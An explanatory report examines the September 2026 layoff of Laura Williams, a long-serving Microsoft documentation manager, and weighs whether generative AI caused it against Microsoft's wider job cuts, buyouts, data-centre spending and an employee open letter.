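# The layoff of a 24-year Microsoft employee who was training engineers to use AI

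## Software documentation and the ways AI can cost a job

In September 2026 Microsoft laid off Laura Williams, a manager of software documentation who had worked there for 24 years. She was teaching Microsoft engineers to write documentation with AI when she was called to the meeting where she learned of the layoff, according to *Éppen a mesterséges intelligencia használatát oktatta, amikor közölték vele, hogy elbocsátják*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in late November.

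AI here means generative AI, software that learns from large amounts of existing material to produce text, code or images on request. According to the Hungarian report's headline, Williams was laid off because of AI, but the article gives no reason from Microsoft. It is harder to tell whether AI led to her layoff than the headline suggests, partly because AI can end a job in several ways, most of which don't involve software taking over the person's work.

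### What a documentation team does

Technical documentation is the guides, reference pages and help texts that explain how a product works. Large software companies employ departments to produce it. *Principal Content Manager*, an undated Microsoft advertisement for someone to run a documentation team, describes a team of eight to ten writers who cover more than half a dozen services in Azure, the company's cloud computing platform.

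A writer starts by asking engineers how a new feature behaves, because much of what they know is in the code or in their heads. Microsoft's *Technical Writer*, another job listing, calls for someone skilled at interviewing engineers and other experts, and at challenging claims that are unclear or lack support. The writer then drafts the page and follows its instructions in the software to see whether they work, while an engineer reads the draft for errors. After publication, the page needs upkeep because the next release of the product may make it wrong.

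Apex Systems' *Senior Knowledge Engineer*, a June 2026 advertisement for a contractor, lists much the same sequence but adds a step before publication in which some of the intended users try the material. The staffing firm does not name its client, but the job is in Redmond, Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, and candidates should know a large documentation platform such as Microsoft's. The team's writers store their pages the way programmers store code, in a shared repository where colleagues review changes before an automated system publishes them. AI tools for programmers can therefore work on documentation too, and the contractor is expected to use them. A Microsoft listing for a senior content developer in Ireland includes AI tools alongside engineers and architects in its list of collaborators.

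The work of keeping documentation up to date is easy to underestimate. *AI for Knowledge Management*, a post on Microsoft's website, discusses the articles that the company's help desk uses to support Microsoft employees. One team of five had to review 3,600 of these articles every six months, or nearly six per person per working day, and a manager there said it was basically their full-time job. Help-desk articles differ from the public guides that Williams worked on, but both go out of date for the same reason.

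AI assistants now also draw on documentation when they answer questions. The manager of the Azure writers has to keep pages accurate and well structured so that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gives good answers from them. Microsoft's *Senior Technical Program Manager*, a job listing for a team that looks after the company's "knowledge assets", includes AI products among the users of those assets, along with customers and support engineers. So AI raises the demand for good documentation while reducing the labour each page takes, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

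### What a knowledge engineering manager does

Williams's title was Principal Knowledge Engineering Manager, and Microsoft uses "knowledge engineering" in more than one sense. Microsoft's *Principal UX Architect* (2026), a January job listing, describes it as structuring a company's rules and goals so that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can reason with them. Apex Systems uses "knowledge engineer" for something closer to a technical writer who can also program.

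Williams's job seems to have been closer to the writer's. Among her achievements, she highlighted her work with the teams that document Microsoft's Intune and Purview. IT departments use Intune to manage and secure employees' computers and phones. Organisations use Purview, a set of data governance tools, to find, classify and protect the information they hold.

No public description of Williams's exact job has turned up, so the closest guide is what Microsoft asks of people who manage technical writers. The Azure manager plans the team's work, resolves schedule and quality problems, and coaches the writers. The manager also meets regularly with engineering teams to learn what they will build next and presses them to contribute documentation. That last duty resembles what Williams was doing the day she was laid off.

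AI is part of the manager's job as well. In August 2026, less than seven weeks before Williams lost her post, Microsoft advertised for someone to lead a team of technical writers on training material for its security products. The job described in *Principal Security Content Manager* (2026) includes adopting AI agents for creating content and setting out what those agents need to do. The advertisement shows that Microsoft still wanted some managers of technical writers and expected them to bring AI into the work, though one vacancy in a different part of the company proves little about Williams's team.

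### Layoffs, dismissals and voluntary exits

In a layoff, the employer dismisses a worker because it is eliminating the job, whereas a dismissal for cause is for misconduct or poor work and leaves the job in place. In 2025, a Microsoft representative said that a round of job cuts had nothing to do with individual performance, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Brutal Layoffs Hit Software Engineers, Product Managers and Its Director*. But an employer that eliminates two of ten similar jobs still has to decide which two people leave, and may consider their performance.

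In October 2026, about a month after Williams left, Microsoft offered buyouts to roughly 60,000 people in four countries, according to *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce* (Stevenson, 2026). A buyout, or voluntary exit offer, is a payment to employees who choose to resign.

In a layoff, the employer chooses which jobs to cut, so the pattern of cuts is a clue to what it thinks it can do without. In a buyout, the employer decides who is eligible but employees decide whether to leave, and their reasons may have more to do with age, savings or another offer than with what AI can do.

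### Four routes from AI to a lost job, and a fifth possibility

Most people picture AI eliminating jobs through substitution, in which AI does a task the employer used to pay a person to do, so the employer needs fewer hours of that person's work. In augmentation, AI makes a person more productive at work they still do. Microsoft's help desk uses AI in both ways. Its software groups resolved support requests by recurring problem and scores how well existing articles cover each one. A score below 40 percent calls for a new article, a score between 40 and 80 percent calls for an update, and a score above 80 percent calls for no change. A human expert then checks the proposed change. The software substitutes for human work in searching and comparing, and it augments the work of the expert, who now starts from a draft.

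Microsoft projects that the system will save the help desk 16,000 hours a year, equivalent to eight full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each. The five reviewers together work fewer hours than that, so the estimate must include other people's time. The company says the staff will use the saved time to help colleagues directly, and it mentions no job cuts.

AI can save hours of work without eliminating jobs. If AI saved a hypothetical team of ten writers a fifth of their hours, eight could produce what ten did before, and two might lose their jobs. But if the company also wanted 25 percent more documentation, it would need all ten. Automating tasks leads to layoffs only when demand grows more slowly than productivity and the employer has no other work for the people.

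Substitution can also affect people whose own tasks AI doesn't do. Forty writers in teams of eight need five managers. If AI does enough of the writing that only thirty-two writers are needed, one manager loses a job too, even though no software can coach writers or settle a schedule. Substitution can also happen between professions. When an engineer documents a feature with AI's help, AI augments the engineer's work, but a technical writer who used to write that page has less to do. For someone in Williams's position, these indirect forms are more plausible than AI doing a manager's whole job.

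A second way AI can lead to layoffs is through the budget, even if it does none of the work. A company that is spending heavily on data centres may look for savings elsewhere and close, say, a documentation team whose work nobody has automated. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft has been cutting headcount to trim costs while investing billions in AI data centres. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) puts Microsoft's spending on equipment in its last fiscal year at $115.9 billion, which is about $520,000 for each of its 223,000 employees. In most of the United States, the usual base pay range for the security content manager tops out at $274,800. Laying off one manager would not pay for a data centre, so if budget pressure explains a layoff, it does so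 through savings targets that a whole division has to meet.

A third route is reorganisation, in which the company rebuilds itself around AI products and some roles have no place in the new structure, even though AI cannot perform them. For example, two documentation teams might merge to serve one AI product, and one of the two managers would leave. A flatter reporting structure also means fewer managers, even if AI cannot do their work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has presented a team of 11 developers as a template for the company, Arshad reported, and GeekWire has linked a wave of executive departures to Nadella's wish to flatten the reporting structure and adjust to AI.

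The fourth route is anticipation, in which managers cut a job now because they expect AI to do the work later. A department might drop two writers from next year's budget, assuming that next year's tools will draft the release notes. If the managers are right, the cut looks like substitution in hindsight. Otherwise, the remaining staff work longer, the documentation gets worse, or the company hires again.

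AI may also have played no part. Companies cancelled products, merged teams, thinned out management and moved work to contractors long before generative AI. When Microsoft began cutting nearly 3 percent of its workforce in May 2025, O'Brien (2025) noted in *Microsoft began its largest mass layoff in years* that the finance chief had spoken of "reducing layers with fewer managers". A documentation manager could lose a job under that policy even if the company didn't use AI.

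### What evidence would tell them apart

Each explanation leads one to expect somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | AI was already producing usable pages before the layoff, and the same output now takes fewer hours | Colleagues or contractors took over the same work and do it by hand |
| Money moved to data centres | Cuts follow a savings target and fall on work that AI does and work that it does not | The division had no savings target, or its payroll kept growing |
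| Reorganisation around AI products | Teams merge or close and reporting lines change at about the same time | The team carries on as before, minus one person |
| Anticipation | Plans refer to what future tools will do; a backlog builds up after the cut | The tools could already do the work when the cut came |
| No part for AI | An ordinary cause, such as a cancelled product; similar cuts in places that use little AI | The new plan for the work depends on AI |

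Some of this evidence is public, because large US employers have to file WARN notices, advance warnings of mass layoffs that can show which kinds of job are being cut. Ford and Day (2025), in *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise*, reported that software engineers were by far the largest single category to receive layoff notices in Washington state. That fits substitution, since AI writes code, but it would also happen if Microsoft employed more software engineers than anything else and cut every kind of job at the same rate. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing each occupation's share of the cuts with its share of the workforce. Even if engineers were clearly overrepresented in the cuts, that would not rule out the budget explanation, because engineers are expensive.

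An employer's own account only partly shows whether AI caused a layoff. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done* (Endicott, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Microsoft's leaders denied that AI was the cause of the cuts but said it was changing how work gets done. Both statements could be true. A company can honestly say that AI has not replaced anyone even if it cut jobs to pay for data centres or to make room for a new structure. Employers also have reasons to choose their words carefully, because investors may like to hear that AI is saving money and the remaining staff may not.

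The explanations can overlap. A division with a savings target may cut its documentation team because managers expect AI to make up for the lost work, so both the budget and the expectations about AI contribute to the layoffs. In such a case, asking whether the person would still have the job if generative AI did not exist makes more sense than looking for a single cause.

The most useful facts for explaining Williams's layoff are details about the team: who runs the work now, whether the writers stayed when the manager left or the whole team went, whether the company advertised a similar post within a few months, and how much of the documentation AI was drafting by then. Figures for a whole company or occupation can make one explanation more likely than another, but they don't include these details.

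## What is reported about the layoff

Public information about Williams's layoff comes from a few short news articles from late November 2026, which seem to be based on a farewell message she posted online. The most detailed is a Hungarian report from itmania.hu. According to that report, Williams was giving engineers a 90-minute session on AI-based documentation when she received an invitation to a meeting, described in its title as an important business briefing. At the meeting, on 22 September 2026, she learned that she was losing her job, and her employment ended the next day. It is unclear from the article how long after the invitation the meeting took place.

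The English coverage supports the main points. According to the summary of *Microsoft employee spent 24 years at the company, got laid off* (2026), from the Indian business magazine Business Today, the invitation surprised Williams while she was showing engineers how AI could help them write documentation themselves. The magazine adds in a picture caption that she thanked colleagues in her farewell message. The Hungarian report also mentions the thanks, along with her work on Intune and Purview.

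No copy of the message has turned up. The most quotable remarks in the coverage are in Hungarian and Telugu, but Williams presumably wrote in English. Translating them back could produce sentences she never wrote, so the remarks are best treated as paraphrases.

### Where the accounts differ

A Telugu-language article from India, published by Andhrajyothy (2026), tells a recognisably similar story, but several details differ from the Hungarian version.

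| | itmania.hu, 27 November | Andhrajyothy, 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Laura | Galara |
| What she was doing | Giving engineers a 90-minute session on AI-based documentation | Running a special training programme on AI |
| How she learned of the layoff | An invitation during the session, then a meeting | An email that arrived during the training |
| Date of the layoff | 22 September | None given |
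| Her view of it | Ironic, and an emphatic close to her career | Humiliating |
| Thanks to colleagues | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Reason for the layoff | AI in the headline, none in the text | None given |

The difference in first name is the easiest to explain. The Telugu version is the usual spelling of Laura with an extra syllable at the front, which looks like a typing error. The surname, job title, employer and 24 years of service all match, so both articles are almost certainly about the same person.

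The email is harder to reconcile with the meeting, because in the Telugu account the email itself contained the news. Meeting invitations usually arrive by email, so someone summarising the story in a hurry could easily have confused the two. The Hungarian version is more likely to be right, partly because it includes the meeting's title, which is an odd thing to invent. It also fits how Microsoft has handled at least one earlier layoff. Mike Kostersitz, a 31-year employee, received a sudden meeting invitation one morning in May 2025 and found out along with about 120 others that their jobs were gone, according to Business Today (2025).

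The Telugu article also opens by complaining about companies that thank their staff and say goodbye in a single email, then uses Williams as the example. A writer with that theme in mind might well have reported an invitation as a dismissal by email.

Two of the three articles mention a meeting invitation, but they may not be independent. The Hungarian article came out three days after the English one and could have drawn on it or on the same source. It embeds a Facebook post from a page called jist.india instead of one from Williams. All three articles go back to one farewell message, so they are closer to a single source than to three independent ones.

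The difference in tone may come from translation. Williams describes the end of her 24 years as an especially emphatic close to a career in software documentation in the Hungarian article, and as a humiliating end in the Telugu one. These could be two translations of the same English phrase, one much freer than the other. They could also come from different sentences, since someone can be hurt by a layoff, see the irony in it and still thank her colleagues. Until the original is found, "humiliating" is better attributed to Andhrajyothy than to Williams.

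### September or November

The coverage dates from November, but the layoff happened in September, if the Hungarian report is correct. The date of Williams's message is unknown. The Telugu article describes the layoff as recent and gives no date, so a reader could easily misdate the layoff.

Andhrajyothy and Business Today published within half an hour of each other on the afternoon of 24 November, Indian time. This suggests both were following something already circulating, perhaps a social media post that began to spread that day or shortly before. But Williams could have written her message at any time in the nine weeks after the layoff.

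Only one outlet gives the September date, but it has some indirect support because Microsoft was cutting jobs in the Seattle region at about that time. On 25 September, *Artists, game designers and producers hit hard as Microsoft cuts 277 jobs* (Bishop, 2026) reported on a Washington state filing that listed the eliminated jobs by title. Software engineering accounts for 60 of them, and art, audio and other game-making roles for 77, which leaves 140 in other categories. Williams's job could be one of those 140, but neither the Hungarian nor the Telugu article gives her place of work. Finding her title in the full list would make the September date much firmer, but its absence would prove little, since she may not have worked in Washington at all.

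According to the Hungarian account, Williams's employment ended on 23 September, one day after the WARN notice, although such notices generally have to come 60 days before a mass layoff. The rule may not have applied to her, or 23 September may have been her last day of work rather than the formal end of her employment. Sixty days from 22 September is 21 November, three days before the first articles appeared. People often post a farewell when they formally leave, so a notice period could explain why the story surfaced two months late, but this is a guess and the dates may be a coincidence.

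Microsoft's buyout offer, which Herrera reported on 26 October, came about five weeks after Williams lost her job. If she left in September, she could not have turned down the buyout, and her job could not have been cut because too few colleagues accepted it. Someone who thought the layoff happened in November might assume either.

### The claim that AI was the reason

Of the three headlines, only the one in itmania.hu gives AI as the cause. The English headline describes Williams losing her job "while training others in AI", which refers to timing. The Telugu headline describes 24 years of work ending with one email and does not mention AI.

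Nothing in the Hungarian article supports its headline. The introductory summary describes whom Microsoft let go and what she was teaching, but gives no reason for the layoff. The article closes with the outlet's own general remarks on what AI in companies means for job security and for experts who help automate work that people used to do. The headline may have come from those remarks. The comments that the Hungarian and Telugu articles attribute to Williams point out an irony, but don't include any claim that AI cost her the job.

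Neither article includes a comment from Microsoft, and no company statement about Williams has turned up. The closest is the company's general denial in July, also reported in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* (Betz, 2026). The denial came eleven weeks before Williams learned of her layoff, so it can't be a response to her case, and it is unclear whether her job was part of the same programme of cuts.

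The best evidence for a link to AI is the English summary's statement that the engineers were learning to create their own documentation. If they were to take over pages that technical writers used to produce, Williams was teaching them to do her department's work. But the same sentence describes her helping them understand how they *could* use the tools, which sounds like an early stage. If AI had already taken over much of the writing by September, the engineers might have needed less of an introduction. The session therefore fits a company that expected savings from AI somewhat better than one that had already made them. This inference is weak, however, because it rests on one sentence by a journalist, and companies also run introductory courses for new staff long after a tool is in general use.

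### How people reacted

According to Andhrajyothy, Williams's post set off a discussion on social media in which people lamented how layoffs turn employees' lives upside down. The article doesn't quote anyone by name or indicate how many people took part, so it is unclear whether the post drew wide attention or only a few sympathetic comments. The reaction it describes concerned the suddenness of layoffs in general more than AI. The English and Hungarian headlines emphasize AI more, which probably helped the story spread from India to Hungary in three days.

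### What one case can show

Williams was at the training session and the meeting, so she is a good source on what she was teaching and how she learned of the layoff. She is a poor source on why Microsoft chose her job, since she was presumably not present when that was decided. Even a complete and accurate copy of her message might not reveal the reason, because employers often tell the people they lay off very little about the decision.

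The timing of the invitation is almost no evidence of why Microsoft laid Williams off. Microsoft must have made the decision before the meeting, and whoever scheduled the meeting may not have known what Williams was doing at that hour. Some coincidences like this are also likely among so many layoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of the 4,800 people whose jobs Microsoft cut in July spent five hours of a 40-hour week teaching colleagues to use AI. Those 48 people would each have spent an eighth of their working time teaching, so about six of them would have received their invitation during a session by chance. The press is far more likely to report one of those six cases than the case of a manager whose invitation arrived during a budget review. Stories like this one would therefore appear from time to time even if teaching colleagues to use AI had no effect on anyone's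 risk of losing a job.

If the reports are accurate, the case shows that an employee can be laid off despite many years at a company and enough skill with AI to teach it. To find out whether such skills make a layoff more or less likely, one would need to compare layoff rates between managers who taught AI to their colleagues and otherwise similar managers who didn't.

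## Microsoft's job cuts, buyouts and stated reasons

Microsoft has not explained Williams's layoff in public, but it has given reasons for its larger job cuts. The main rounds and offers from May 2025 to October 2026 were these:

| Date | Measure | People | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Layoff | About 6,000 | Many divisions; in Washington state, software engineers above all |
| July 2025 | Layoff | About 9,000 | Xbox, sales and other divisions |
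| April 2026 | Retirement offer | About 8,750 eligible, around 3,000 accepted | Long-serving US employees |
| 6 July 2026 | Layoff | About 4,800 | Sales, consulting and Xbox |
| 22 September 2026 | Layoff | 450 to 600 | Mostly Xbox |
| 26 October 2026 | Voluntary exit offer | About 60,000 eligible | Selected teams in four countries |

### The layoffs of 2025

About a third of the jobs Microsoft cut in May 2025 were in Washington, where it planned to lay off 1,985 people, according to OPB (2025). A spokesperson called the cuts "necessary to best position the company for success in a dynamic marketplace", a reason that could apply to almost any layoff. Microsoft did not respond when reporters asked whether AI had played a role.

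A month earlier, Nadella had said that AI was writing up to 30 percent of the company's code, which shows that it was in wide use at Microsoft by then. Many of the people who lost their jobs were software engineers, but his figure doesn't show how many engineers AI had made unnecessary, because their work also includes deciding what to build, reviewing other people's code and finding faults.

Microsoft cut another 300 jobs at its headquarters in June. In July it cut close to 4 percent of its workforce, which Fortune (2025) estimated at about 9,100 people. The closest thing to a general reason was still the aim of having fewer layers of management, which finance chief Amy Hood had described to investors in April along with the aim of "building high-performing teams".

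Microsoft laid off more than 15,000 people in 2025, Herrera reported, but its headcount has barely fallen. It had 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026, 5,000 fewer than a year before, even though it laid off about 9,000 in July 2025 alone. Apart from that layoff, roughly 4,000 more people must have joined the company than left it. Microsoft therefore seems to have been changing who works there more than shrinking. This fits reorganisation better than it fits AI doing the staff's work across the board, but the inference is limited without knowing which jobs the new employees took.

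### The retirement offer of spring 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 7 percent of its 125,000 US employees, or some 8,750 people, its first buyout offer on this scale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026). Employees qualified if their age and years at the company added up to 70 or more. They were to receive details on 7 May and then had 30 days to decide, as Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* reported. The offer was open only to senior directors and below, and excluded employees whose pay included sales incentives, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees*.

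Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, presented the offer as a chance for veteran staff to leave "on their own terms". She also said the company wanted to move faster and simplify its operations, Herrera reported. Moran, an outside expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about the offer, gave a more practical reason for choosing buyouts. Before a layoff, an employer has to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits, and a buyout avoids much of that work. Speaking of companies in general, Moran thought buyouts were becoming popular because AI and financial pressure had led companies to decide they needed fewer employees.

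Williams was probably eligible for this offer under the rule of 70. With 24 years of service, she needed to be at least 46, as nearly anyone who joined Microsoft after university and stayed that long would be. She also had to work in the United States, rank no higher than senior director and have no sales incentives in her pay. None of the coverage of her layoff mentions the offer, which a little over 30 percent of eligible employees accepted.

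Microsoft later reported "lower-than-expected expenses" for the programme (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*). Fewer people may have accepted than the finance department had planned for, or those who accepted may have cost less than expected. If fewer people accepted, some divisions may still have needed to find savings when the new financial year began in July. That could explain why a long-serving manager lost her job in September without any change in what AI could do, but there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

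### The 4,800 jobs of July 2026

On 6 July Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1 percent of its workforce. It also published Coleman's memo explaining the decision to employees, *The latest in our company transformation*. The cuts were mostly in Xbox and the commercial organisation, which sells to businesses.

Press reports use the figure 3,200 for two different groups of job cuts. Xbox was to lose 3,200 jobs, 1,600 immediately and 1,600 more by the end of the 2027 financial year, according to ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026). The 4,800 immediate layoffs included the first 1,600 Xbox jobs. Although Xbox got most of the attention, the other 3,200, or two-thirds, were outside gaming, as *Microsoft's layoffs extend beyond Xbox* (Conditt, 2026) reported.

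Microsoft gave detailed reasons for the cuts at Xbox, and they had little to do with AI. Asha Sharma, who runs the division, wrote that its business was "not healthy" and that its profit margins were a third to a tenth of those at comparable companies. Xbox's subscription service had done worse than expected, and small independent studios were now competing with the large publishers. "We simply spread ourselves too thin," Sharma told Fortune (2026).

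The connection to AI is clearer in the commercial cuts. Coleman linked them to Frontier Company, a new Microsoft unit that places engineers with customers to help them use new technology. Millward describes the unit as part of Microsoft's push into AI for businesses. If Microsoft wants more engineers in its customers' offices and fewer salespeople and consultants, the people leaving lost their jobs because the company is changing how it sells AI.

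### The cuts of 22 September

Microsoft announced another round of layoffs the day Williams reportedly learned of hers. A spokesperson said the company was laying off 268 Xbox employees in Washington as part of a wider cut of 500 to 600 jobs, according to OPB's *Microsoft lays off 268 Xbox employees in Washington state* (2026). KIRO 7's *Microsoft cuts 300 more Washington jobs as gaming division continues its restructuring* (2026) gives a lower total of roughly 450, citing the Seattle Times, and adds that most of the cuts affected Xbox. The layoffs were part of a plan Sharma had announced in July. Microsoft was grouping its game studios under fewer publishers and moving development of the next Halo game to its Activision subsidiary, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft cuts hundreds more jobs, shifts next ‘Halo’ game to Activision*.

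The date matches Williams's case, but she worked on Intune and Purview, which are not part of the games division. None of these reports mentions a documentation or security team. Frank Shaw, then Microsoft's communications chief, said the company had not targeted any particular role and that the layoffs affected a broad range of Xbox employees.

The state filing that Bishop described makes a link even less likely. It lists 277 jobs, and OPB reports that 268 Xbox employees in Washington are losing their jobs. If both figures are right, at most nine of the jobs in the filing were outside Xbox, so it is unlikely to include someone who documented business software.

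Microsoft may have laid off small numbers of people in other divisions on the same day, perhaps because its personnel department prefers to handle departures together, but this is speculation. Coleman had warned in July that "other parts of our business will need to make similar changes". Williams's layoff can't be tied to any round that Microsoft has announced, so Sharma's reasons for the Xbox cuts can't be assumed to apply to it. If she had worked on games, those reasons would have been a good argument that AI had little to do with her layoff.

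### The exit offer of October 2026

The October offer came too late to affect Williams's departure. *Microsoft makes new 'voluntary exit' offer* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it had no age or service requirement and matched the company's standard severance. In the United States, that severance includes at least eight weeks' pay, continued stock vesting, health care and help finding a new job, Herrera reported. Employees in the US, Canada, Britain and India had until the first week of December to accept, and those who accepted would leave on 31 December.

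Microsoft's buyout gives employees up to level 64 on its internal scale one week's pay for every six months at the company, and those at levels 65 to 67 two weeks, according to *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments* (Deutscher, 2026), which cites Business Insider. Unless Microsoft caps the total, an employee with 24 years of service would get 48 weeks' pay at the lower rate and 96 weeks' at the higher. If laid-off employees get the same terms, Microsoft would save almost nothing in the first year by cutting someone with that much service, and would save money sooner by cutting recent hires.

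Microsoft chose the 60,000 eligible employees, 27 percent of its workforce, by team. The offer covered teams in finance, human resources, Xbox and Windows, and those responsible for Copilot and other AI products. It excluded marketing, the commercial business and security, according to Devadasan in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*. This selection is strange if the aim was to remove people whose work AI could do, because it included people who build Copilot but excluded marketing staff, who write a lot of text, which generative AI does well. Microsoft markets Intune and Purview as security products, so Williams's former colleagues may also have been excluded.

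Microsoft had not published the number of acceptances by 4 December, when Devadasan reported that the company expected fewer than 3,000 people, or less than 5 percent, to accept. Millward calculated that 18,000 would leave if people accepted the offer at the same rate as the one in spring. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because the spring offer went to people who were often near retirement, whereas the October one went to employees of any age and paid them no more than they would get if Microsoft laid them off. The October offer makes sense mainly for someone who already plans to leave or expects to lose the job soon.

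Coleman described the new offer as a way to give employees more choice and, unlike in July, did not mention AI. The investment bank KeyBanc thought Microsoft was trying to protect its profit margins as the cost of AI infrastructure rises, Millward reported. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, pointed out that Microsoft's workforce had grown quickly during the pandemic and was still relatively large after several rounds of cuts. He thought some of these jobs might have been cut even without generative AI.

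### What the July memo rules out

Coleman wrote in the July memo that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI," which is Microsoft's most direct statement on the subject. The statement covers only the roles eliminated on 6 July, and the company has published no similar denial for the later layoffs.

The denial rules out cases where software takes over the whole job of someone who was laid off, but it does not clearly rule out the more common case, where software takes over some tasks from many people. Coleman went on to write that "some of the tasks we do every day can now be automated". If the time saved let a team of ten get by with eight, a manager could truthfully say that AI had not replaced the other two, because no software had taken over either person's whole job, even though both would still be employed if the tools did not exist.

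Coleman wrote in the memo of aligning "our investment, people, and energy" with the company's priorities. Moving money from salaries to data centres would be one way to do that, but Coleman did not mention data centres or a savings target, so the memo is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Coleman gave reorganisation as the reason, writing that Microsoft had to change what it did and how it was organised because technology and customers' needs were changing. Engineering teams across the company would also "evolve their structure and priorities". When engineering teams merge or move to other products, the documentation teams that serve them are likely to follow. The memo gives no details of the engineering changes, so it is unclear whether they had reached Intune and Purview by September.

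Coleman's statement also leaves open whether Microsoft cut jobs because it expects AI to do them later. Coleman wrote that the roles "are not being" replaced by AI. A department head who cut a job in July because next year's tools should be able to do it could honestly say this. ABC News paraphrased Coleman as saying that none of the roles *will be* replaced by AI, which would be a promise about the future.

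ABC News also reported that Coleman attributed the layoffs partly to the upheaval AI has caused in the technology industry. That reading is reasonable, but the memo's passage on the reasons for the cuts refers to technology in general, and AI comes up only in the denial and the remarks after it. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether these were AI-attributed layoffs, meaning job cuts for which the employer itself names AI as a reason.

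Coleman was in a position to know whether the denial was true, and lying would have been risky because thousands of employees could see who or what took over the work. The denial is also easy to believe for Xbox, because the division's finances explain the cuts well enough. The same statement would be harder to make about technical documentation, since AI can already draft pages and engineers were learning to use it for that purpose. Even if the denial was entirely accurate in July, it is therefore weak evidence about a documentation manager laid off in September.

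Coleman also reported that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, including 500 in July. If those 500 would otherwise have lost their jobs, the company found new roles for roughly one in ten of the people at risk that month. The memo doesn't give enough detail to check this, and some of the 500 may have moved for other reasons. Williams, who had 24 years of experience and could teach engineers to use AI, would seem a good candidate for such a move, but it is not known whether Microsoft looked for another role for Williams.

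### Payroll and data centres

Microsoft was highly profitable when it made these cuts. The company as a whole did not need to cut costs to become viable, though Xbox may have. According to OPB, Microsoft had just reported quarterly net income of more than $25 billion when it announced the May 2025 layoffs. Deutscher reported that in the quarter that ended in June 2026, revenue was $90.01 billion, up 18 percent from a year earlier, and adjusted earnings were $4.74 per share. Assuming about 7.4 billion shares, that is roughly $35 billion of profit for the quarter.

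Microsoft's capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, has grown even faster than its revenue. Spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion in the year to June 2025 to $115.9 billion the following year, according to Devadasan. PBS and Herrera reported higher figures, probably because theirs include data centres that Microsoft leases. PBS put expected AI infrastructure spending for the earlier year at about $80 billion, and Herrera reported a projection of $145.3 billion for the later one. On either measure, spending rose by about 80 percent.

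Could the layoffs have paid for this? Suppose that each of the 4,800 jobs cut in July cost Microsoft $250,000 a year, counting salary, stock and benefits. This is an assumption, since the average for these jobs is not public. The yearly saving would be

4,800 × $250,000 = $1.2 billion.

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the June quarter. A full year's savings from the job cuts would cover 2.9 percent of that, or less than three days of spending. Even if each job cost $400,000 a year, the savings would cover less than 5 percent.

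That comparison makes the savings look smaller than they are, because Microsoft would save the $1.2 billion every year, while it buys a given data centre once and spreads the cost over the years it is in use. If the equipment lasts six years on average, the $41 billion reduces profit by about $6.8 billion a year, and the savings from the layoffs offset nearly 18 percent of that. A whole year's spending of $115.9 billion would reduce profit by about $19 billion a year, and the savings would offset about 6 percent of that. Both percentages exclude severance, which would reduce the first year's savings considerably.

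The figures show that Microsoft didn't have to lay people off to afford its data centres. Executives may still be cutting costs where they can because depreciation is reducing profit margins and investors are watching, as KeyBanc suggested about the October offer. Saving $1.2 billion a year would be worthwhile for that reason, even though it would pay for only a small part of the equipment. But Microsoft would save the same amount if it cut the jobs to simplify its structure or because AI had taken over some of the work, so the size of the saving doesn't show why it cut them.

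Revenue per employee has a similar weakness as evidence that AI lets each person do more. It rose from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in a year, according to the KeyBanc report that Millward cites, and some of the rise may come from employees doing more with AI. But Microsoft also rents out computing power, and a new data centre brings in a lot of revenue with few additional staff, so the figure would have risen even if every writer and engineer had worked exactly as they did the year before.

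## What other Microsoft workers say

In early November 2026, about six weeks after Williams's reported layoff, the press reported on an open letter in which Microsoft employees object to how the company makes them use AI. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) quotes the letter: "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse." The letter has no known connection with Williams, but it concerns the company where she was teaching engineers to write with AI.

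### The open letter

The letter's writers call themselves "concerned Microsoft workers" and address both their colleagues and the company's leaders. Kanchwala's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* reports that they include current and former employees. It is unclear how many people signed, as WinFuture's *Microsoft-Mitarbeiter rebellieren* (2026) reports only that there were many. It also reports that the letter was circulating before Microsoft announced its October buyout offer, so the offer didn't prompt the letter, though it helped draw attention to it.

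Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because the group is open to interns, vendors, contractors and staff of subsidiaries such as GitHub and LinkedIn, as well as Microsoft's full-time employees. A thousand signatures would equal less than half a percent of Microsoft's workforce, and some of the signers might work for other companies.

The signatories write that work at Microsoft has become "joyless and demoralizing" for many employees, and they link the decline to the period when the company increased its spending on AI. They also blame heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and the risk that AI will replace them. They say managers push them to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and no reason given except speed. They say they then lose time learning new tools, fixing poor output and withdrawing features that don't work well.

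If writers also spend much of their time fixing AI's output, the tools save less time than they seem to, and AI is less likely to have taken over the work of Williams's team by September. But the complaint, as WinFuture describes it, is about developers cleaning up code, and documentation may be different. Managers might also still cut jobs because they expect next year's tools to need less fixing.

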